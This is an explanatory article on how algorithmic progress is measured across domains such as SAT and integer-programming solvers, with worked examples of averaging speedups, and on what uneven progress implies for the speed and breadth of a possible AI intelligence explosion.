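# How unevenly algorithmic progress spreads across domains, and what that means for AI takeoff

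## Algorithmic progress, how it is measured, and why it bears on takeoff

Algorithmic progress means that a computer program can achieve more on the same hardware or, equivalently, get the same result with less computation. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, and two algorithms that always give the same answer can take very different numbers of steps.

Finding a driving route is a familiar example. The classic method, Dijkstra's algorithm, starts at the driver's location and searches outward through the road network, nearest junctions first, until it reaches the destination. On a map, the searched area looks roughly like a disc around the start. A later version searches from both ends at once and stops soon after the two searches meet. Two discs of half the radius cover half the area of the original disc, so the two-way search should be about twice as fast. In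 the measurements for Western Europe's roads in *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (2015), a survey of the field, it finds the same route about 1.8 times as fast on the same machine. The speedup is this ratio of the old running time to the new one for the same result.

A faster phone would also find the route sooner. That is hardware progress, and in practice it usually arrives together with algorithmic progress. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) divides the training of AI models into two steps. Developers first buy computing operations, and the hardware determines how many they get for their money. The algorithm then determines how well the model performs for a given number of operations. Training a program to recognise the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000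 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Hardware and algorithms both improved in those years, and the price alone does not show how much each contributed.

Separating the effects of better software from those of better hardware requires holding one constant. The most direct way is a time leap comparison, which runs old software on new machines and new software on old machines. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes one such experiment, on programs for logic problems, and also notes that some fields stagnate while others improve quickly. This unevenness matters beyond computer science because AI is itself software.

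### From better software to takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It might take anywhere from months to decades. AI might pull ahead in nearly all intellectual work at about the same time, or in a few fields long before the rest.

The idea that takeoff could be abrupt goes back to a 1965 passage by the mathematician I. J. Good, quoted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026). Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good called this an intelligence explosion.

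In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI software, even though the hardware stays the same. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, focus on this version partly because its feedback loop is short. A lab can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction.

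1. AI systems take over the work of AI research.
2. Their research improves AI software, so the same chips do more.
3. Better software means more AI researchers, and better ones, on those chips.
4. The stronger workforce improves the software faster than its predecessor did, and each round takes less time than the last. (This is the speed step.)
5. The gains reach well beyond AI research, into most kinds of intellectual work. (This is the breadth step.)

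The first step is under way. According to figures from the AI company Anthropic that Chan and colleagues cite, AI systems completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

The third step rests on arithmetic. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to one working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives a workforce of about 20 million, with a factor of ten of uncertainty either way. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need about as much computation to run as today's systems do. On that assumption, software that halves the computation per task immediately doubles the workforce. Ord writes this relation as AI labour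 equals computing power times software efficiency.

"More and better" combines two things that Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates: efficiency, the research output per unit of computing power on tasks that AI can already do, and capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In Tadepalli's model, a software intelligence explosion needs both to grow fast enough. A surplus of one does not make up for a lack of the other, just as no number of first-year students can replace one exceptional researcher. Ord makes a related complaint that many recent models of the feedback loop track only efficiency. They therefore describe a "labour explosion", in which the number of equally able workers grows, and leave out the growth of intelligence itself. Speedups are mainly evidence about efficiency and bear on capability only indirectly.

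Uneven progress could break the argument at steps 4 and 5. First, it could limit the speed of research, which includes having ideas, writing code, running experiments and waiting for results. If better software makes most of these jobs very fast but leaves one unchanged, that job soon takes up most of the time. Chan and colleagues list tasks that resist automation as one of four frictions that might hold the loop back. The other three are diminishing returns to research, limits on computing power and data, and processes that take a long time, such as training runs of three months or more. They think the evidence so far, which is thin and mixed, suggests that the loop could overcome all four.

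Algorithmic gains can also fail to spread beyond the domain where they arose. A program that solves logic puzzles a thousand times faster than its predecessor may be no better at translation. Chan and colleagues allow that AI could become superhuman at mathematics or computer security long before it becomes superhuman in general. One reason they give to expect such unevenness is that in mathematics and coding, a model can make its own attempts, check them quickly and learn from the successes. In biology, checking may require a slow and expensive experiment. A takeoff could then be fast in some fields and slow in others, which would give society more time to respond than the simple version of the argument implies.

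### Grace's six domains

The historical record offers evidence on whether software progress is typically fast and whether it is typically broad. Grace (2013) examined that record in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. Katja Grace was then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI. She reasoned that once intelligence becomes a matter of algorithms, the history of existing algorithms is a sensible guide to its pace. She wanted to know how fast algorithms improve, whether they improve smoothly or in jumps, whether progress speeds up or slows down, and how much comes from big insights rather than later tinkering. She suggested that if algorithms dependably doubled in performance every six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long.

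She was cautious about that inference. Machine researchers might be more productive than human ones, and mature AI would attract far more investment than projects such as chess programs did, so past rates could underestimate future progress. She therefore wanted to know how results depend on effort, but effort is hard to observe. Even when a program has one author, nobody knows how many hours went into it or how many of its ideas came from other people, so most of her data describe only results.

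The six domains were logical satisfiability (SAT), games (chess and Go), factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research (mainly planning and scheduling) and machine learning. Grace gathered competition results, rating lists, record tables and software makers' own tests rather than running the programs herself. Where the hardware had changed along with the software, she estimated the hardware's contribution and attributed the rest to algorithms. She called the result a collection of "first glances".

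She found that gains from algorithmic progress were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware progress. The comparison makes most sense in orders of magnitude. If better hardware made programs 100 times faster over some period, better algorithms would have made them another 10 to 100 times faster. She also found that improvement tended to be incremental and fairly smooth on a scale of years. *Trends in algorithmic progress*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, repeats the estimate "with low confidence" and warns that the findings have not been updated for developments since 2013.

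Factoring shows why low confidence is about right. Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it, and some encryption depends on this being hard for large numbers. From the 1970s to the end of Grace's data, the largest number factored by general methods grew from around 20 digits to 222, at an apparently steady rate of about 5.5 digits a year. The computation behind each record also grew, by a factor of about ten thousand after 1990, because record-setters could use as much computer time as they liked. Grace therefore could not say how much of the growth in digits came from better algorithms. A proper measure would show how many digits were feasible in a fixed time, or compare the computation each record used with what a number that size would have needed without better algorithms, but she found no good basis for either.

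For physics she relied on a 2004 report by Keyes and colleagues, *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*. Its chart of magnetic fusion simulations shows effective computing speed rising exponentially, with about as much of the rise due to software as to hardware. A more extreme case in the report is the simulation of spin systems, which are simplified models of magnetic materials. Between 1970 and 1995 faster computers sped these up about a thousandfold, and better theory and algorithms gave a further factor of ten million. Measured in orders of magnitude, the second gain is more than twice the first, far above Grace's range of 50 to 100 percent. She mentions it as an anecdote and doesn't change her headline estimate. She also notes that the report was making a case for funding such simulations, which was a strong reason to pick examples with impressive software gains.

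Grace worried about this kind of selection throughout her study, because the problems people talk about may be the ones where progress has been unusually fast or, sometimes, unusually slow. People publish retrospective surveys when there is progress to report. She therefore gave more weight to competitions, which fix their tests before anyone knows the results, than to histories compiled afterwards. She also gave more weight to problems that researchers had singled out early. With her figures for integer programming, a kind of optimization with an especially fast record, she warned that the field had come to attention because of its improvements.

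Even if every domain were picked at random, a second bias would remain, because what is easy to measure tends to improve faster than what is hard to measure, particularly when developers use the measurement to guide their work. Grace's example is speech recognition. It is easy to record how accurate a program is in one setting, and much harder to record how many settings it works well in, which is often what users care about. Convenience probably shaped the choice of domains too. In the comments under MIRI's announcement, also titled *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, one reader asked why these six were natural ones to study, and another supposed that they were mostly the ones with the most accessible data.

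Grace advised treating many of the estimates as optimistic. An optimistic sample is still useful for the speed step because it gives an idea of how fast progress can get when it goes well. It is much less useful for the breadth step, which depends on what happens in slow and hard-to-measure fields, because those fields are the most likely to be missing from the sample.

### Two ways to measure

Researchers can express an improvement in software as the reduction in computation needed to reach a fixed result, or as the improvement in the result from a fixed amount of computation. Pilz and colleagues call the corresponding consequences the access effect, in which more people can reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect, in which everyone can get more from the same budget. Both measures come from the same curve relating computation to performance, but one gives more usable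 numbers than the other.

If we hold the result fixed, we measure progress as a speedup, a ratio that means much the same thing in any field. If we hold the computation fixed, we measure progress in the field's own units, such as rating points for chess programs or percentage accuracy for image classifiers. Equal gains in these units may not be equally valuable. Grace points out that one extra percentage point of accuracy in machine translation is probably worth much more at 90 percent than at 30. The choice of unit can also determine whether progress seems to be slowing. If a program's error rate falls from 20 percent to 10 and then to 5, the second gain in accuracy is half the size of the first, but each step halves the number of errors. Accuracy also has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues observe that classifiers of handwritten digits have exceeded 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s,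 so later advances can barely improve the results, though they may still reduce the computation needed.

A speedup can't be calculated if the old program never reaches the result, because there is no old time to divide by. Also, a test usually covers hundreds of instances (single concrete problems, such as one formula or one production plan) whose speedups differ greatly, so researchers have to summarize them in one number.

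### Why the choice of average matters

An invented example shows how much that step matters. On the same machine, an old program solves five instances in 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds, and a new program solves them in 1, 5, 10, 10 and 10 seconds.

| Invented instance | Old time (seconds) | New time (seconds) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 100 | 10 | 10 |
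| D | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| E | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

The new program is 309 times faster by total time, since it takes 36 seconds for the whole set and the old program took 11,111. The arithmetic mean of the five speedups is 223. Instance E almost entirely determines both figures. The geometric mean of the speedups, which is the fifth root of their product, is 18. The median, the speedup of the middle instance, is 10.

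Another candidate gives the lowest figure. It assumes a workload in which the old program spent equal time on each kind of instance. If that time is 100 seconds, the workload contains a hundred copies of A and a hundredth of a copy of E. The 500 seconds of old work now take 100 + 50 + 10 + 1 + 0.1, or about 161 seconds, which is a speedup of about 3.

Grace chose this last method for her SAT data. The times in that competition ranged over about six orders of magnitude, so the slowest instances would have dominated a total. She also took the spread as a sign that the organisers cared about easy and hard instances alike. The method is equivalent to taking the harmonic mean of the speedups, and it is still used. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026), a study of how fast AI-written software repairs run, notes that several related works use the harmonic mean, usually because they compare everything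 with one fixed expert solution.

Grace noticed that her method understates progress. Running times depend partly on chance, and the method gives extra weight to instances on which the old program happened to be lucky. Suppose chance alone decides whether an instance takes 10 seconds or 20, and one instance goes from 10 to 20 while another goes from 20 to 10. Nothing has improved, but the first now takes twice its old time and the second takes half, for an average of 1.25, an apparent slowdown of 25 percent. The arithmetic mean of the speedups overstates progress instead. On the same two instances it is also 1.25, but that represents an apparent gain of 25 percent.

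Fleming and Wallace criticized the arithmetic mean for this flaw in *How not to lie with statistics*, a 1986 article on computer benchmarks. They argued that averaging ratios this way leads to mistaken conclusions, and recommended the geometric mean instead. With the geometric mean, a doubling and a halving cancel, and swapping the two programs does not change which one rates better. *Guidelines for Experimental Algorithmics in Network Analysis* (2019) also suggests the geometric mean for combining speedups, but notes that experts still disagree about which mean suits which purpose.

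Unfinished runs make the problem worse. Testers set a time limit, and the slower program hits it more often. With a limit of 2,000 seconds, the old program in the invented example would have failed on instance E. The tester might then drop E, or treat it as if the old program had solved it in exactly 2,000 seconds.

| Method (invented example) | True times | E dropped | E counted as 2,000 seconds |
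|---|---|---|---|
| Equal old time | 3.1 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Median | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Geometric mean | 18 | 6.7 | 13 |
| Arithmetic mean | 223 | 28 | 63 |
| Total time | 309 | 43 | 86 |

Dropping the unfinished instance removes the largest gain in the set. *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (2021) has a similar problem comparing optimization software on one processor and on many. Finishing times can be compared only on instances that both versions finish, so the result depends heavily on the choice of instances. Counting the time limit as the solving time preserves some of the gain but still understates how slow the old program was. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) makes this point about a well-known series of tests of optimization software, in which the early versions probably hit the limit most often, so the measured progress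 was an underestimate. Grace treated unfinished SAT runs as infinitely long when she took medians, which do not depend on the length of the longest run, and left unfinished runs out of her averages.

Current practice in optimization is a compromise. *H-PDLP* (2026), which presents a solver for linear programs, counts failed runs as taking the full time limit and reports a shifted geometric mean, calculated by adding ten seconds to every time, taking the geometric mean, and subtracting ten seconds from the result. The shift limits the effect of differences between tiny running times. It also handles instances with a recorded time of zero, which occur in those tests and would make an ordinary geometric mean zero. On the true times of the invented example, the shift alone changes the result from 18 to about 27.

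Averaging affects how smooth measured progress looks, as well as how large. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* attributes the smooth progress on those optimization tests partly to each figure combining many problems of different difficulty. A single problem can go from intractable to easy in one release while the average rises slowly, so Grace's smooth curves are weaker evidence against sudden jumps on particular problems than they appear.

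Which average to prefer depends on the use. For a firm that runs instance E all day, the figure for E is the relevant one. For the speed step of the takeoff argument, the equal-time figure is the closest match, because a research group divides its time among different jobs and cannot skip the ones that have not improved. If the five instances stood for five jobs that each used to take a day, all five would now take about 1.6 days in total. Even if the last four jobs took no time, the first would still take a day, so the speedup could not exceed a factor of 5.

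## Speedups in SAT solvers

SAT (satisfiability) is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs and software, typically by writing a formula that can be true only if the design contains an error. The field has unusually good records of its progress. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, point out that SAT was one of the first problems with regular competitions, and that researchers agreed on a standard file format in 1993, so old solvers can still read new formulas.

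A solver receives the formula as a list of clauses. Each clause offers alternatives joined by "or", and a solution has to satisfy every clause. A small formula with three variables looks like this:

1. not A, or B
2. not A, or C
3. not B, or not C

Clause 1 means that if A is true, B must also be true. Clause 2 says the same about A and C, and clause 3 forbids B and C from both being true. Setting A to false, B to true and C to false satisfies all three clauses, so the formula is satisfiable. Three variables have only eight possible assignments, but each additional variable doubles the number, so a formula with 100 variables has about 10^30.

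### How clause learning shortens the search

In the early 1990s the dominant method was a backtracking search known as DPLL, after its inventors Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. It guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows, and backs up when it gets stuck. On the small formula it might go like this:

1. The solver guesses that A is true.
2. Clause 1 now forces B to be true, and clause 2 forces C to be true.
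3. That violates clause 3. The solver has hit a conflict, so it takes back its guess and sets A to false.
4. Clauses 1 and 2 now hold whatever B and C are. The solver guesses that B is true, clause 3 forces C to be false, and the search is over.

A single conflict eliminated half of the eight assignments, but in a large formula DPLL can waste a lot of work finding the same conflict again. Suppose the three clauses are part of a formula with many more variables, and the solver has guessed values for 20 unrelated ones before it gets to A. It tries A as true, runs into the conflict, and sets A to false. Later, a conflict elsewhere makes it revise one of the 20 earlier guesses, which also discards its value for A. The solver tries A as true again and hits the same conflict. In the worst case this happens once for every combination of the 20 values, or about a million times.

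Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which became the dominant method in the late 1990s, also traces each conflict back to its cause. In this example, clause 3 failed because B and C were both true, and both followed from A. The 20 other guesses played no part. The solver therefore adds a new clause, "not A", to the formula. This clause follows from the original three, so it can't remove any solutions. It keeps A false from then on, so the solver reaches this conflict once instead of a million times. The solver can also jump straight back past guesses unrelated to the conflict.

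Most learned clauses contain several variables and rule out less than this one does, because longer clauses prune less. Formulas that describe chips or programs tend to yield useful short clauses, because a conflict often arises inside one small component regardless of what the rest of the design is doing. In a random formula, any variable may be tied to any other, so the learned clauses are usually long. This is the usual explanation, but Fichte and colleagues caution that there is still no good theoretical account of how solvers behave in practice.

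João Marques-Silva, who helped develop the early CDCL solver Grasp, collected solving times that show how much the change could matter. Grace reproduces them, and a selection follows, in seconds.

| Instance | 1994 | 1996 | 1998 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf1355-638 | 1,805 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| ssa2670-136 | 41 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| dubois100 | over 3,000 | 11.85 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 2dlx__bug005 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | 2.9 |
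| c6288 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 |

In another of Marques-Silva's comparisons, the first instance took 311 seconds with Posit, a backtracking solver from 1994, and 0.02 seconds with Grasp, a speedup of about 16,000 times in two years. Over the next five years, solvers became only about 11 times faster on it. On ssa2670-136, they became 34 times faster over the same two years. No solver in either comparison, up to one from 2008, solved c6288, which comes from a circuit for multiplying numbers.

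Some instances took longer with later solvers. The instance 4pipe_4_ooo took 17 seconds with a 2003 version of Chaff, 111 seconds with MiniSat from the same year and 45 seconds with PicoSAT from 2008. Marques-Silva picked his instances to illustrate how fast the field was moving, and it is unclear what hardware he used, so the table is poor evidence of typical gains, though good evidence of how large they can get. However, faster machines can't account for a 16,000-fold speedup in two years.

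### Better solvers against better machines

Fichte and colleagues ran the time leap comparison mentioned in the previous section. Their old machine was a 1999 Pentium III, and their new one was a server they bought in 2019. The old solvers were Jerusat, siege and Forklift, all from 2003. The new ones were Glucose, from 2016, and CaDiCaL and MapleSat19, both from 2019. Each solver ran on the same 200 instances, with 900 seconds for each instance. The table gives the range of instances solved by the three solvers in each group.

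| | Old solvers | New solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Old machine | 38–43 | 72–105 |
| New machine | 71–105 | 184–188 |

The old solvers on the new machine solved an average of 91 instances, and the new solvers on the old machine solved an average of 92. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware over those two decades, which would put SAT at or above the top of Grace's range of 50 to 100 percent of hardware's contribution.

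The tie depends on the choice of solvers. Fichte and colleagues also computed a virtual best solver for each team, which uses the team's fastest solver for each instance. By that measure, the old solvers on the new machine solve more instances, 134 to 124. The first version of the study used a different trio of old solvers, which averaged only 80 instances on the new machine, and the virtual best solvers tied at 124. Fichte and colleagues later replaced zChaff, which had given nine wrong answers, and Grasp, which had a bug in the part that reads the formula.

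Hardware and algorithmic progress also seem to reinforce each other. Moving to the new machine raised the average number of instances solved by about 50 for the old solvers and 94 for the new ones. The gap is wider among programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who implemented several generations of methods in the same plain style. His DPLL solver handled 6 instances on both machines, while his CDCL solver went from 30 on the old machine to 98 on the new one. If every extra variable doubles the work, a machine ten times as fast can handle only three or four more variables in the same time, so twenty years of hardware progress can add almost nothing to what a bad enough algorithm can solve.

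Some apparent algorithmic progress may in turn depend on newer hardware. MapleSat19 won the 2019 competition, but on the Pentium it solved only 72 instances, 33 fewer than Glucose. Fichte and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suspect that its developers tuned it closely to modern processors with large memory caches.

These figures are counts of instances solved within 900 seconds, not speedups. How much a speedup raises the count depends on how many instances lie just beyond the limit. The set's designers deliberately filled it with instances of medium difficulty, so the same speedup can add few solved instances at one point and many at another. This alone could produce part of the apparent reinforcement. The comparison between the two mixed teams is safer because both had the same instances and time limit.

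### Typical gains between competitions

Grace measured actual running times, comparing the SAT competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011. Among the industrial and handcrafted instances, 189 appeared in two consecutive competitions and had a solution to compare. She took the fastest time by any competitor on each instance, so her figures describe the virtual best solver of each year rather than any single program. Under her equal-time method, an instance took on average 65 percent of its earlier time after two years, a reduction of 19 percent a year. This is a speedup by a factor of about 1.5 every two years, compared with a factor of 16,000 in Marques-Silva's most dramatic case.

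The improvements behind this modest average were spread almost evenly, from nearly no reduction in running time to nearly a full reduction. About 6 percent of the instances changed by less than one percent, and a few took two to ten times longer than before. Running times fell by 13 percent a year up to 2009 and by 36 percent a year after that. The 2011 organisers had switched to a newer processor with more memory, but Grace doubted that this could explain the whole difference.

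Harder instances improved more:

| Earlier solving time | Instances | Annual reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 20 | 9% |
| 1 to 100 seconds | 59 | 14% |
| Over 100 seconds | 110 | 24% |

Chance probably explains some of this pattern, since an instance that was slow through bad luck one year will tend to look better the next. If the rest is real, progress on any particular instance slows as that instance gets easier. Grace drew that conclusion because it bears on whether improvement can speed up further improvement. The overall rate could still hold up if hard instances replace those that have become easy.

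The competitions also include random formulas, generated afresh each year from the same recipes, and 25 of these recipes produced results in more than one year. For each recipe, Grace looked at the 25th percentile, the time within which the fastest quarter of instances were solved. This time increased for virtually all the recipes where it had been under a second, rising by an average of 57 percent over two years, but fell to 12 percent of its old value where it had been over 100 seconds. The 75th percentile did not show this pattern. Developers can't prepare for particular random formulas, yet 75th-percentile times for random formulas as a group fell by 29 percent a year, at least as fast as for the published ones. Grace inferred from the overall results that tuning to known instances was not a large part of the progress she measured.

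Her summary puts SAT progress at 5 to 15 percent a year, lower than most of her tables suggest. By either figure, the planned comparison shows far slower progress than the hand-picked one.

### The dispute over stagnation

Grace's data end in 2011. In 2019 Marques-Silva told a workshop that there had been "no major performance breakthrough" in SAT solving for close to two decades, and Karem Sakallah, who developed Grasp with him, said the same at a seminar in 2023. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) replied in *The SAT Museum*. They tracked down competition-winning solvers going back to 1992, in some cases by asking their developers to search old computers, repaired the code so it would compile today, and ran all the solvers on the same 2016 processors with a limit of 5,000 seconds.

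Recent test sets might favour recent solvers, so Biere and colleagues kept the sets from different years apart. The counts below for the 2011 instances come from *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023), and the others come from *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2024). The anniversary set is a large collection from the 2022 competition.

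| Solver | 2011 set (300) | 2022 set (400) | 2023 set (400) | Anniversary set (5,355) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm1 (1992) | 19 | 14 | 51 | 831 |
| Grasp (1997) | 35 | 7 | 15 | 795 |
| Chaff (2001) | 103 | 47 | 87 | 1,715 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 193 | 190 | 141 | 3,027 |
| MapleCOMSPS (2016) | 217 | 237 | 181 | 3,570 |
| Kissat (2021) | 245 | 284 | 223 | 3,953 |
| SBVA-CaDiCaL (2023) | – | 272 | 285 | 3,906 |

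Solvers clearly kept improving after 2008, on old instances as well as new ones. Between MiniSat and the 2021 Kissat, the number of solved instances rose by 27 percent on the 2011 set and by 49 percent on the 2022 set. The larger gain on the newer set gives the objection some support.

Whether any of these gains counts as a breakthrough depends partly on how the word is defined. Biere and colleagues describe most yearly gains as slow, with a larger jump every three to five years. One jump came around 2006 with preprocessing, which simplifies the formula before the search begins. In the three-clause example, a preprocessor could merge clauses 1 and 3 into "not A, or not C", which eliminates B. Merging the result with clause 2 eliminates C and leaves "not A", the same clause that CDCL learned from its conflict. A second jump came in 2016 on the older test sets and in 2019 on the two newest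 of the original study. The winning solvers are all still refinements of CDCL, so Marques-Silva and Sakallah may be right that nothing has matched the arrival of clause learning. But if they mean that solvers have hardly improved since then, they are wrong.

Biere and colleagues also acknowledge that they have a stake in the answer, because all of them compete in or organise the competitions. Developers test new solvers on instances from earlier years, so a newer solver has usually been tested during development on instances that an older one was not.

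Surprisingly, the backtracking solver Boehm1, from 1992, beats Grasp on three of the table's four sets, even though Grasp introduced the clause learning that helped so much on Marques-Silva's instances. Biere and colleagues report that Boehm1 solved 57 of the 2021 instances. Three of these were not solved by any other solver in the collection, which includes three decades of competition winners.

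The top-ranked solver has kept changing in the newest competitions. The University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* reports that a new version of Kissat won all three gold medals in the main track, with the runners-up far behind. The margins were smaller a year later. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas et al., 2025) lists AE-Kissat-MAB first with 327 of 400 instances solved, ahead of solvers with 321 and 317. AE-Kissat-MAB led because of its results on satisfiable formulas, and it did not place in the top three on unsatisfiable ones.

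The 2026 winner solved 276 instances, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), an account by a research group in Karlsruhe. The organisers had changed both the instances and the computers, so this figure is not evidence of decline. The winner combined Kissat with Satsuma, a tool for symmetry breaking. If a formula describes ten identical machines, for example, swapping two of them in a failed attempt gives another attempt that must also fail. Symmetry breaking adds clauses that keep the solver from trying most of these duplicates.

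SAtRes's own solver, Mallob, competed with far more hardware. On 32 processor cores it solved 300 instances in at most 1,000 seconds each, and on 800 cores it solved 301 in at most 200 seconds each. Measured in core-seconds, the 800-core runs could use 32 times as much computation per instance as the single-core winner, and they solved 9 percent more instances than it did. They also delivered answers much sooner.

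### Tuning and transfer

In the main competitions, each solver runs with one setting on every instance. The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge, held in 2013 and 2014, allowed tuning. A program automatically adjusted each solver's parameters on training instances from one family, such as formulas from a particular kind of hardware test, and the organisers then scored the tuned solver on other instances from the same family. On some families, tuned solvers took a few seconds on instances where they had previously hit the time limit. On others, tuning changed little. The gains held on new instances from the same family, but the challenge did not test whether they transferred to other families. Solvers are tuned to each family separately because the best settings differ.

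Results from the 2023 competition hint at how progress differs across families of instances. Contestants submit some of the instances, and that year several teams had focused on techniques for hard combinatorial puzzles. Biere and colleagues suspect that these teams also submitted puzzles that suited their techniques. The winner, SBVA-CaDiCaL, solved 62 more of the 2023 instances than the 2021 Kissat did, but 12 fewer of the 2022 instances. CaDiCaL from 2019 came second on the 2023 set, ahead of the winners from 2020, 2021 and 2022.

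Solver improvements carry over just as unevenly to other uses of the same solvers. Many programs call a SAT solver repeatedly on slightly different formulas. MaxSAT programs, for example, try to satisfy as many clauses as possible when no assignment satisfies them all. Biere and colleagues cite a study in which Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested competition winners from 2016 to 2020 in this role and found no improvement over the much older MiniSat, except on two families of instances. But the newer CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a wide margin at finding the variables that have the same value in every solution, a task that also uses repeated calls.

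## Speedups in linear and integer programming solvers

Variables in SAT formulas can only be true or false. Many planning problems in industry also involve quantities, such as litres of fuel or numbers of trucks, and companies often solve them with linear programming (LP). LP is a method for finding the plan that maximizes or minimizes a total, such as profit or cost, within a set of limits. "Linear" means that making twice as much of something uses twice the resources and earns twice the profit.

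Suppose a small factory makes tables and cabinets:

| | One table | One cabinet | Available per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting | 6 hours | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Painting | 1 hour | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Profit | $500 | $400 | |

The best plan is 3 tables and 1.5 cabinets a week, which uses all the hours and earns $2,100. That works if a half-built cabinet can wait until the next week. If the factory can only make whole pieces, the problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which some or all of the variables must be whole numbers. Rounding the LP answer doesn't solve it. Rounding up to two cabinets would take 26 hours of cutting, more than the factory has, and rounding down to one earns only $1,900. The best whole-number plan is four tables and no cabinets, which earns $2,000.

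### How a solver works

On a graph of tables against cabinets, the plans within the limits form a polygon, and one of its corners is always a best plan. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, moves from corner to corner along the edges. For the factory, it might start from the plan of making nothing, move to 4 tables ($2,000), and then to 3 tables and 1.5 cabinets ($2,100). The next corner, 3 cabinets, earns only $1,200, so the method stops. Barrier methods, also called interior-point methods, move through the inside of the polygon instead. On a large problem, they usually need far fewer steps than simplex, but each step involves solving a large system of equations. Neither method is always faster, so commercial solvers include both.

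A MILP solver starts by ignoring the whole-number requirement and solving the resulting LP. It then uses branch and bound:

1. The LP gives 3 tables and 1.5 cabinets, for $2,100. No whole-number plan can earn more than this.
2. The solver splits the problem in two, one part with at most one cabinet and the other with at least two. The split excludes 1.5 cabinets but no whole-number plan.
3. With at least two cabinets, the best plan is two of each, for $1,800. The solver keeps this as its best plan so far.
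4. With at most one cabinet, the LP gives 3⅓ tables and one cabinet, for $2,067. The solver splits this part again. At most three tables gives $1,900, and at least four gives $2,000.
5. Nothing is left that could beat $2,000, so the search ends.

This search tree has five nodes, each an LP. Trees for real instances can have millions of nodes, and much of the progress in MILP has come from making them smaller.

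Cutting planes are extra limits that exclude fractional answers without excluding any whole-number plan. Adding an eighth of the factory's cutting limit to a quarter of its painting limit shows that the total number of pieces can't exceed 4.5. The total must be a whole number, so it is at most 4. With that limit added, the LP gives four tables, and the solver doesn't need to branch. A cut is much like a learned clause in SAT, because both follow from the original problem and reduce the search.

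Heuristics are methods that quickly find good whole-number plans, but not necessarily the best ones. If a heuristic had found the four-table plan at the start, the solver could have dropped every part of the tree that couldn't beat $2,000.

Presolve simplifies the problem before the search. Robert Bixby, who developed CPLEX and co-founded Gurobi, two leading commercial solvers, shows how much this can matter with a small example in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2015). In slightly simplified form, the goal is to maximize x + y when 2x + 2y is at most 1 and both variables can be any integer, positive or negative. The LP gives x + y = 0.5. Splitting on x doesn't help, because y can always change to compensate, so branch and bound never finishes. Presolve can divide the constraint by 2 and round the limit down, which gives x + y ≤ 0 and solves the problem.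 Bixby found the same flaw in a customer's model with only 51 variables, on which the solver had made no progress after 1.4 days and 32 million nodes.

The presolve rule makes an enormous difference to that model but none to a model without the flaw. Many parts of a solver are similarly specialised. Clique cuts need groups of yes-or-no decisions of which at most one can be yes, multi-commodity flow cuts need a network that carries several kinds of goods, and symmetry detection needs interchangeable parts. But simplex, barrier, and branch and bound work on any instance of the right type, as do the mixed-integer cuts that Ralph Gomory published in 1960. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Bixby and Edward Rothberg switched off one kind of cut at a time. Performance suffered most when they switched off Gomory's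 cuts, which were the oldest kind.

### Progress from 2001 to 2020

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compares two generations of commercial solvers on the same modern computer. The old generation was CPLEX 7, Xpress 14 and, for LP only, MOSEK 3. The new one was CPLEX 12.10, Gurobi 9 and Xpress 8.11, with MOSEK 8.1 and COPT 1.4 for LP. The comparison uses the fastest solver of each generation on each instance, called the virtual best solver. Around 2010 the three main commercial solvers were about equally fast on average, but on some instances the fastest was 1,000 times faster than the slowest.

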